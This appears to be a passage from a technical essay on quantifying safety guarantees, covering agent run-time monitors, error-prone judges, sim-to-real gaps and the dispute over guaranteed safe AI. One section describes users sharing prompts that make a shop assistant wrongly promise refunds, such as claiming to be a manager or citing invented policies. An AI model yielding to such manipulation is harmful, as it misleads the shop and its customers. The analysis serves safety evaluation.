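| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Halting runs at random would reduce both by the same share, so the gap between the last two columns shows how well the chain distinguishes dangerous runs from harmless ones. At the strictest halting threshold, the gap is only 12 points. Warnings work better because the agent can correct its plan and still finish the task.

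Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for this agent to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. They describe the monitor as useful in practice, not as certified. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only errors in the counts. It would not cover causes missing from the states, which can badly distort a chain, as in the glare example.

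Before using such a chain, an engineer should check that it fits the recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests. The first compares how many steps successful runs take in the chain and in the recordings. The second checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known, which it should not in a Markov chain. On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous state did matter, the first test rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all of them. Matching step counts are therefore weak evidence of a good fit.

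The paper also describes building chains for seven artificial agents and testing those chains on new runs. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. But the data came from true Markov chains with some noise added, so the result does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains. Testing the method on real agents' logs remains future work.

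### Choosing features for text

Engineers largely agree on which features matter on a road, because they can infer most of them from the physics of braking and the optics of a camera. They have no such list for emails, where length, spelling, tone, language and sentence order might all affect the assistant's reply. A single template holds all of these constant, much as an environment program that doesn't specify the weather may produce only scenes at noon under clear skies.

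A language model used as the renderer produces more varied wording, but it can change the facts. If it turns "29 days ago" into "over a month ago", the program still treats a refund as the correct answer, while the assistant correctly refuses one based on the email. Lumos allows such rewriting tools but checks only that they return text. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that no program can guarantee the content is right. An engineer could use a third model to extract the facts from each email and compare them with the drawn values, though that model also makes mistakes.

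### When the judge is wrong

A certificate bounds how often the judge reports a violation, which may differ from how often one occurs. Suppose the shop's judge is wrong about 5% of replies and reports no violations in 1,000 test emails. Then, with 95% confidence, it reports violations in at most 0.3% of replies. But all of its errors might be missed violations, so the shop can only conclude that the true violation rate is at most 5.3%. More test emails would reduce the 0.3% but not the 5%, so the shop can never certify more than 95% of replies as acceptable.

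The opposite error has a similar effect. If the assistant never breaks the rule but the judge wrongly reports 5% of its replies, there will be about 50 reports in 1,000 emails, and the upper limit is 6.3%. If the judge's errors are independent, it would clear all three replies in a three-reply conversation only 86% of the time (0.95³).

The shop can correct for these errors if it knows their rates separately. Let *f* be the rate of reported violations, *a* the share of good replies that the judge wrongly reports, and *b* the share of violations that it overlooks. The true violation rate is then

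(f − a) / (1 − a − b).

If *a* and *b* are both exactly 5%, the upper limit drops from 6.3% to 1.4%. If the shop knows only that each lies between 4% and 6%, the worst combination gives a limit of 2.5%. Even with unlimited test emails, the limit would fall only to 1.1%, because *f* would settle at 5% while *a* could still be 4%. Estimating *a* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 good replies checked by hand. Estimating *b* as precisely takes a similar number of violations, which may be hard to find.

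Chaudhary and colleagues say that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, but leave the design of better judges to other research. Specifications with a known correct answer, such as the name of a drug, make this less of a problem because the judge only has to find that answer in the reply.

### Users who adapt

Users of a language model search for prompts that make it misbehave and share the ones that work, whereas drivers rarely search for a manoeuvre that makes an automatic brake fail. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the shop's assistant promise a late refund, and the program generates that phrase in 1 of 10,000 emails. A test with 1,000 emails will miss it 90% of the time. If the phrase then spreads on a forum and appears in 5% of emails about late orders, the assistant will wrongly promise refunds in at least 5% of those cases. The certificate was valid for the program's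 original distribution of emails, which customers' emails no longer follow.

The adaptive conversations in Lumos address only part of this problem. The simulated user reacts to the model's replies, but it follows a fixed rule and starts over in every run.

Treating the user's text as an unresolved choice would cover every possible adaptation, but Chaudhary and colleagues consider isolated failures inevitable when a model accepts so many inputs, so the worst-case probability of a violation would likely be 1. A more useful compromise is to leave open only the choice between listed strategies, such as claiming to be a manager or citing an invented policy. If 1,000 runs of each of 20 strategies produce no violations, we can be 95% confident that every strategy's violation rate is at most 0.6%.

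That limit also holds for any mixture of the 20 strategies, even one that changes from week to week. It does not cover strategies missing from the list, and it applies only to a single attempt. A customer who makes 100 independent attempts could have up to a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, so the shop also needs to limit how often one customer can ask.

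## Checking the program against the real world

Every bound so far describes runs of the program, and the real world may produce different runs. Total variation distance measures how different. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

t = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A,

where P is the program's distribution over runs and Q is the world's. "The car gets too close" is one such event, so its real probability differs from the program's by at most *t*. If a proof limits the program's failure probability to 0.01% and *t* is 5%, the proof supports a limit of only 5.01% on the road.

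Suppose the program generates clear weather in 90% of runs and low sun in 10%. On the road, 85% of drives are clear, 10% have low sun and 5% have fog. For a finite list of outcomes, *t* is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (5% + 0% + 5%) / 2 = 5%. If the car fails in every foggy drive, its real failure probability is about 5%. A better proof would hardly help, because lowering the proven limit to 0.001% would lower the limit for real drives only to 5.001%.

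Small errors also add up over a run. If the program's distribution for the next state is off by at most 0.2% at every step, the distributions over runs of 30 steps can differ by up to about 6%. Conditioning can magnify the error further. If the distributions over runs differ by 5% and an alarm sounds in 10% of runs, the whole discrepancy may fall within the runs with an alarm, and half of them could fail.

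A limit on probability ratios would be much more useful for rare failures. If no run is more than twice as likely in the world as in the program, a proven failure probability of 0.01% becomes at most 0.02% in the world. But this condition fails if the world can produce even one kind of run that the program excludes, such as a run with fog in the example.

Recorded data can't put an upper limit on *t* without further assumptions. Suppose the real gap between two cars always took one of a billion fixed values scattered between 10 and 50 metres. A program that draws the gap from a continuous range gives those values a total probability of zero, so *t* would be 100%. But 10,000 recorded gaps would look just like draws from the program. Data can only show that *t* is at least a certain size, so each check below tests for a particular kind of error.

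### Varying the uncertain numbers

Sensitivity analysis changes the program's uncertain parameters and recomputes the failure probability. In the earlier glare example, the car crashes after three misreadings in a row, and glare causes almost all crashes. The crash probability is therefore close to *g* × *m*³, where *g* is the frequency of glare and *m* the misreading rate in glare.

| Frequency of glare | Misreading rate in glare | Crash probability |
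|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.2% |
| 15% | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 3.4% |
| 15% | 0.7 | 5.1% |

Changing one parameter at a time would miss the last row. If the requirement allows a crash probability of up to 4%, each change alone looks acceptable, but the two together violate the requirement.

The formula also shows that *m* should be measured more carefully than *g*, because raising *m* by a tenth raises the crash probability by a third, while the same increase in *g* raises it by a tenth.

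When the error is confined to known parameters, this analysis gives much tighter limits than total variation. Raising the frequency of glare from 10% to 15% changes the distribution by *t* = 5%, so the total variation limit on the crash probability is 7.2%, but the true value is 3.2%. However, an engineer can vary only the numbers in the program, so if the program leaves out fog, no setting of its parameters will reveal the problem.

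### Searching recorded data for simulated failures

A network may fail in simulation because of the way the simulator renders images. One way to check is to run the network on real images of the same situation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds such images automatically. An engineer describes the situation as a Scenic program, and the algorithm returns every labelled image that the program could have produced.

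A label lists the objects in a picture with their positions, headings and types. It matches if the program gives it a probability (or probability density) above zero. The picture may contain extra objects, so a program with two cars also matches a scene with two cars and a cyclist. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It assigns each object in the program to an object in the label.
2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. If one car is "ahead of" another, for example, the position of the car behind comes first.
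3. For each feature in turn, an SMT solver checks whether the program could produce the labelled value. If so, the algorithm fixes that value and moves on. Otherwise, it tries another assignment of objects.
4. Finally, it checks the program's `require` lines.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 pictures from nuScenes, a public data set of drives, and compared its results with those of three people. It found every picture all three people had selected, plus others they had missed. For a pedestrian in a junction, it returned 58 pictures, but 8 were wrong because of inaccurate labels, such as a position in the road for a pedestrian who was on the pavement. For a car cutting in from the right, neither the algorithm nor the people found any match. An engineer who has seen the car fail in that situation in simulation then knows to collect pictures of it.

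*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to behaviour over time. Its algorithm turns each behaviour into a state machine and checks whether the machine could have produced the labelled sequence of actions. If the labels do not record a value that the program draws, the algorithm accepts any value the program could have drawn. For example, if the program makes a driver change lane at a random distance between 1 and 15 metres from an obstacle, the algorithm accepts either staying in the lane or changing lane anywhere in that range.

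The new algorithm classified 16 of 20 short videos correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. Those two models, both from 2024, also had to identify the objects involved. The algorithm's errors again came from faulty labels. It took a fraction of a second per query with two objects but timed out at 10 seconds with eight, because eight objects can be assigned in as many as 40,320 ways.

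Both studies tested only the search and did not run a perception network on the pictures or videos it found, so they do not show how often simulated failures recur in real data. The number of matches also limits how precisely such a test could estimate a network's error rate. If a network made no errors on the 50 correct matches for the pedestrian scenario, the upper limit on its error rate there would be 5.8% at 95% confidence, provided the pictures were independent. The scenario with two crossing vehicles had only seven matches, which would give a limit of 35%.

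The same search can test the environment program as a whole. Suppose 30 of 1,000 independently recorded drives match nothing the program can produce. Then, with 95% confidence, the program excludes at least 2.2% of real drives, so *t* is at least 2.2%. Even if every drive matches, *t* may still be large, because the program can produce a drive but give it the wrong frequency. The nuScenes labels also don't record weather or light, so a drive in glare would match a program that never produces glare.

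### Repeating simulated cases on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated cases with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2020 experiment of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. It turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway, and then continued. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy along the pedestrian's path.

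The researchers built a detailed copy of the site in the LGSVL driving simulator. They wrote the scenario in Scenic with three random features: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement. The researchers chose two unsafe cases, three marginal ones close to simulated failures, and two clearly safe ones, then drove each several times.

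| Simulated case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

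Both unsafe cases failed on the track at least twice, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Five of the eight runs (62.5%) were unsafe, so the simulator was good at finding situations worth testing. But eight runs are too few to estimate a general rate of recurrence, and they come from only two hand-picked cases. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% interval would span 24% to 91%.

The cases that were safe in simulation matter more for bounding the failure probability, because they make up 98% of the total. One of the 15 track runs of such cases was unsafe. If the same share of all such cases were unsafe on the track, the real failure probability would be about 8%, not 2%. This estimate is probably too high, since most of those runs repeated marginal cases. The clearly safe cases had no failures in five runs, but with so few runs, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 45% at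 95% confidence.

The researchers also compared whole trajectories. They simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's timing from the track, and measured the Skorokhod distance, which is the largest deviation between two trajectories in position or timing. If this distance were proven never to exceed 1 metre or second, for example, a requirement that held in simulation with enough margin for such a deviation would also hold on the road. The measured distances averaged between 5 and 11, which the researchers considered too large to derive guarantees from simulation alone.

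Some of the difference came from the experiment itself. A person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown, and Apollo failed to drive from one of the recorded starting positions. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 on the same scale.

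Better equipment could reduce these errors, but track tests would remain expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A simulator can be useful even if it is wrong, as long as somebody measures its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms that handle objects. They draw a large number of situations at random, simulate all of them, and also carry out a small random subset with the real robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

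average success in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulations. In the 50 situations that also have a real trial, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 40 times in reality, a difference of −8 percentage points. Adding this correction to the 90% gives an estimate of 82%. The correction removes the simulator's bias, so the estimate is correct on average however poor the simulator is.

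The uncertainty depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree. If they agree in most pairs, the correction varies little, and simulations can replace some of the real trials. If they are unrelated, the simulations add nothing. Badithela and colleagues compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, and report needing 20 to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. They also show a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

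*Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related technique, control variates, to driving and four-legged robots. The method starts with the average real result, then simulates the same situations. If the simulated results are better than the simulator's overall average, the real tests were probably easier than usual, so the method lowers the estimate by a suitable multiple of that difference. With unlimited simulations and a correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real results, a given precision requires about half as many real tests.

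This is the strongest kind of evidence about the real system, because it does not assume that the simulator is accurate. It still requires the real trials to be a random sample of the situations the system will face, and ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If simulation and reality agree in every one of 299 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 1% of situations, and every disagreement could be a real failure that the simulator missed. Showing that such failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 real runs without one.

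### Measuring the renderer

In a closed loop, a picture affects the car only through the network's estimate. An engineer can therefore compare the network's estimates on simulated and real pictures, even if the pictures don't look exactly alike. This requires simulated and real pictures of the same labelled scenes.

Suppose the network detects an obstacle at 30 metres in 95% of real pictures and 97% of rendered ones. The two distributions of estimates then differ by 2 percentage points in total variation. If the car takes three pictures on its approach, and the difference is at most 2 points each time regardless of what happened before, the renderer adds at most 6 points to the failure probability. An engineer has to compare sequences of pictures, as well as single ones, to check that earlier events don't push the difference above 2 points.

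*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) bounds how much a driving policy's output changes when real observations replace simulated ones. The policy relies on a segmentation network, which assigns each part of a picture to a category such as road or vehicle. On average, the output changes by at most *L* × ε, where ε is the average difference between the simulated and real observations and *L* is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of difference in the input. If *L* is 2 and ε is 0.05, the average change is at most 0.1. A better segmentation network reduces ε without retraining the policy.

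The average error can be small even when rare errors are large. With an average change of 0.1, the output could still change by 1 in up to a tenth of cases, and those may be the cases in which a braking system fails. For deep networks, the smallest provable value of *L* is often so large that the bound is too loose to be of much use.

### Certified bounds on the gap

Several recent papers claim formal bounds on the simulation-to-reality gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) gives an example of why such bounds are needed. The example uses a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed with an earlier method that assumed the simulator had no randomness. In a simulator with random noise, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision.

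Their method bounds the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, separately for each state and action:

1. They choose sample states so that every possible state is close to one of them, and run the simulator many times from each sample with every action.
2. They compare the average next state with the model's prediction, and fit a function that lies above all the differences, with a margin for sampling error.
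3. They add an allowance for states between the samples, based on how quickly the functions can change.

A designer can then treat the resulting function as a limit on an unknown disturbance and build a controller that tolerates that disturbance. The first step takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, as does checking a system by dividing its state space into cells.

The stated confidence also needs correcting, because the proof limits the sampling error for each state-action pair separately, while the conclusion requires the limit to hold for all pairs at once. With 1,000 pairs, the standard way to guarantee this takes 1,000 times as many simulator runs per pair.

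Sangeerth and colleagues compare one model with another, a detailed simulator that they assume closely approximates reality. Their result therefore does not bound the gap between the simulator and reality. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network to represent the same kind of difference between a model and a simulator.

*SPiDR* (2025) includes the real system in its bound, which uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every real car stops 1 centimetre later than in the simulator, the total variation distance can be 100%, because no stopping point is the same, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre. The Wasserstein distance is useful when a requirement has a safety margin. Suppose the real and simulated distributions of the smallest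 gap between two cars have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres. Then at most 10% of the probability moves by 1 metre or more, so the real chance of a gap below 5 metres is at most the simulated chance of one below 6 metres, plus 10 percentage points.

The main term in *SPiDR*'s bound is the spread of outcomes across simulators with different parameters. The bound is wide wherever their predictions of the next state differ, and a controller can avoid those states. But the simulators can all make the same wrong prediction, for instance if none of them models ice. Calculations on simulators alone can't rule this out, so any such bound depends on an assumption that links the real system to the simulated ones.

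### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

If an engineer can't show in advance that the program's assumptions will hold, the car can check some of them while it drives. In 2022, Seshia and colleagues recommended that verification tools find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the system to meet its requirement. Ideally, these assumptions are as weak as possible, and reliable sensors can monitor them. At the time, this had worked only in simple cases.

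Some assumptions are easy to monitor. If the program covers gaps of 10 to 50 metres, a radar can detect a gap outside that range, such as 8 metres. Comparing the camera's estimates with the radar's can reveal a high rate of misreadings. Checking frequencies takes weeks of data from a fleet, so it can't protect the current drive. For example, if the program assumes low sun in 10% of drives and 20 of the first 100 drives have it, the assumption is probably wrong, since a count that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the 10% figure were right.

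A monitor improves the bound if the car has a safe fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to the driver. Suppose the program's assumptions fail in 5% of runs, and the monitor detects 90% of these cases in time. The undetected cases, 0.5% of all runs, could all end in failure, so the real failure probability is at most 0.01% + 0.5% = 0.51%, compared with 5.01% without the monitor. This assumes that the fallback never fails and that the program describes the other 95% of runs correctly.

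Detecting a failure "in time" can be difficult. At 20 metres per second, a monitor that takes half a second to react leaves the car 10 metres less in which to brake. The 90% detection rate also needs evidence from runs in which the assumptions fail. A monitor can check only what somebody thought to measure. If dirt on the lens causes the misreadings and the car has no second sensor to compare with, the monitor may detect nothing.

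### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond cars and robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems in general come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, as in the methods above.

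Andrew Dickson and other critics reply that they see no prospect of an adequate model of open environments. A taxiway has a known shape and few moving objects, but an AI system that gives medical advice or writes software for the public affects human bodies, organisations and people who adapt to it. A proof that its actions are harmless would need a model of all these effects, and nobody has one. On this view, better verifiers don't help, because the error is in the model, as when *t* is 5% and the proven limit is 0.01%.

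The proposal partly anticipates this objection. It requires only as much detail as the specification and the system's use demand, not a complete model of the world. A proof that a car keeps its distance needs limits on how hard other cars brake, but not the drivers' reasons for braking. Where details are unknown, the model should, if feasible, allow more than can happen. A probabilistic program can do this with unresolved choices and intervals. An explicit model also has a practical advantage over an informal safety argument, since other people can inspect its assumptions, test them against data and monitor them.

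But a model can allow too much, like the traffic models in which other cars may do anything. The proposal therefore depends on finding models broad enough to include what really happens, yet narrow enough for the proof to succeed. This seems achievable for a lane-keeping system on a closed road. The earlier example of the refund emails suggests that it is not achievable for an assistant that talks to the public, because even a list of 20 customer strategies leaves out those that nobody has thought of.

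*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single model. This handles disagreement between known models, but someone still has to estimate the probability that all of them are wrong. If that probability is 1%, and the failure probability is at most 0.01% in every listed model, the upper limit on the overall failure probability is about 1.01%. A limit of one in a million would require near certainty that the list includes an adequate model. The critics' case is strongest here, because justifying that much confidence would take millions of real runs or a very well-understood environment.

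Part of the disagreement is about what future tools could achieve, which practical attempts can test. In 2024, the British research funding agency ARIA started the Safeguarded AI programme to develop such tools and try them in specific applications. David Dalrymple, who is first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, initially led the programme. The result would be convincing if developers published a bound before deployment and the bound later held in use.
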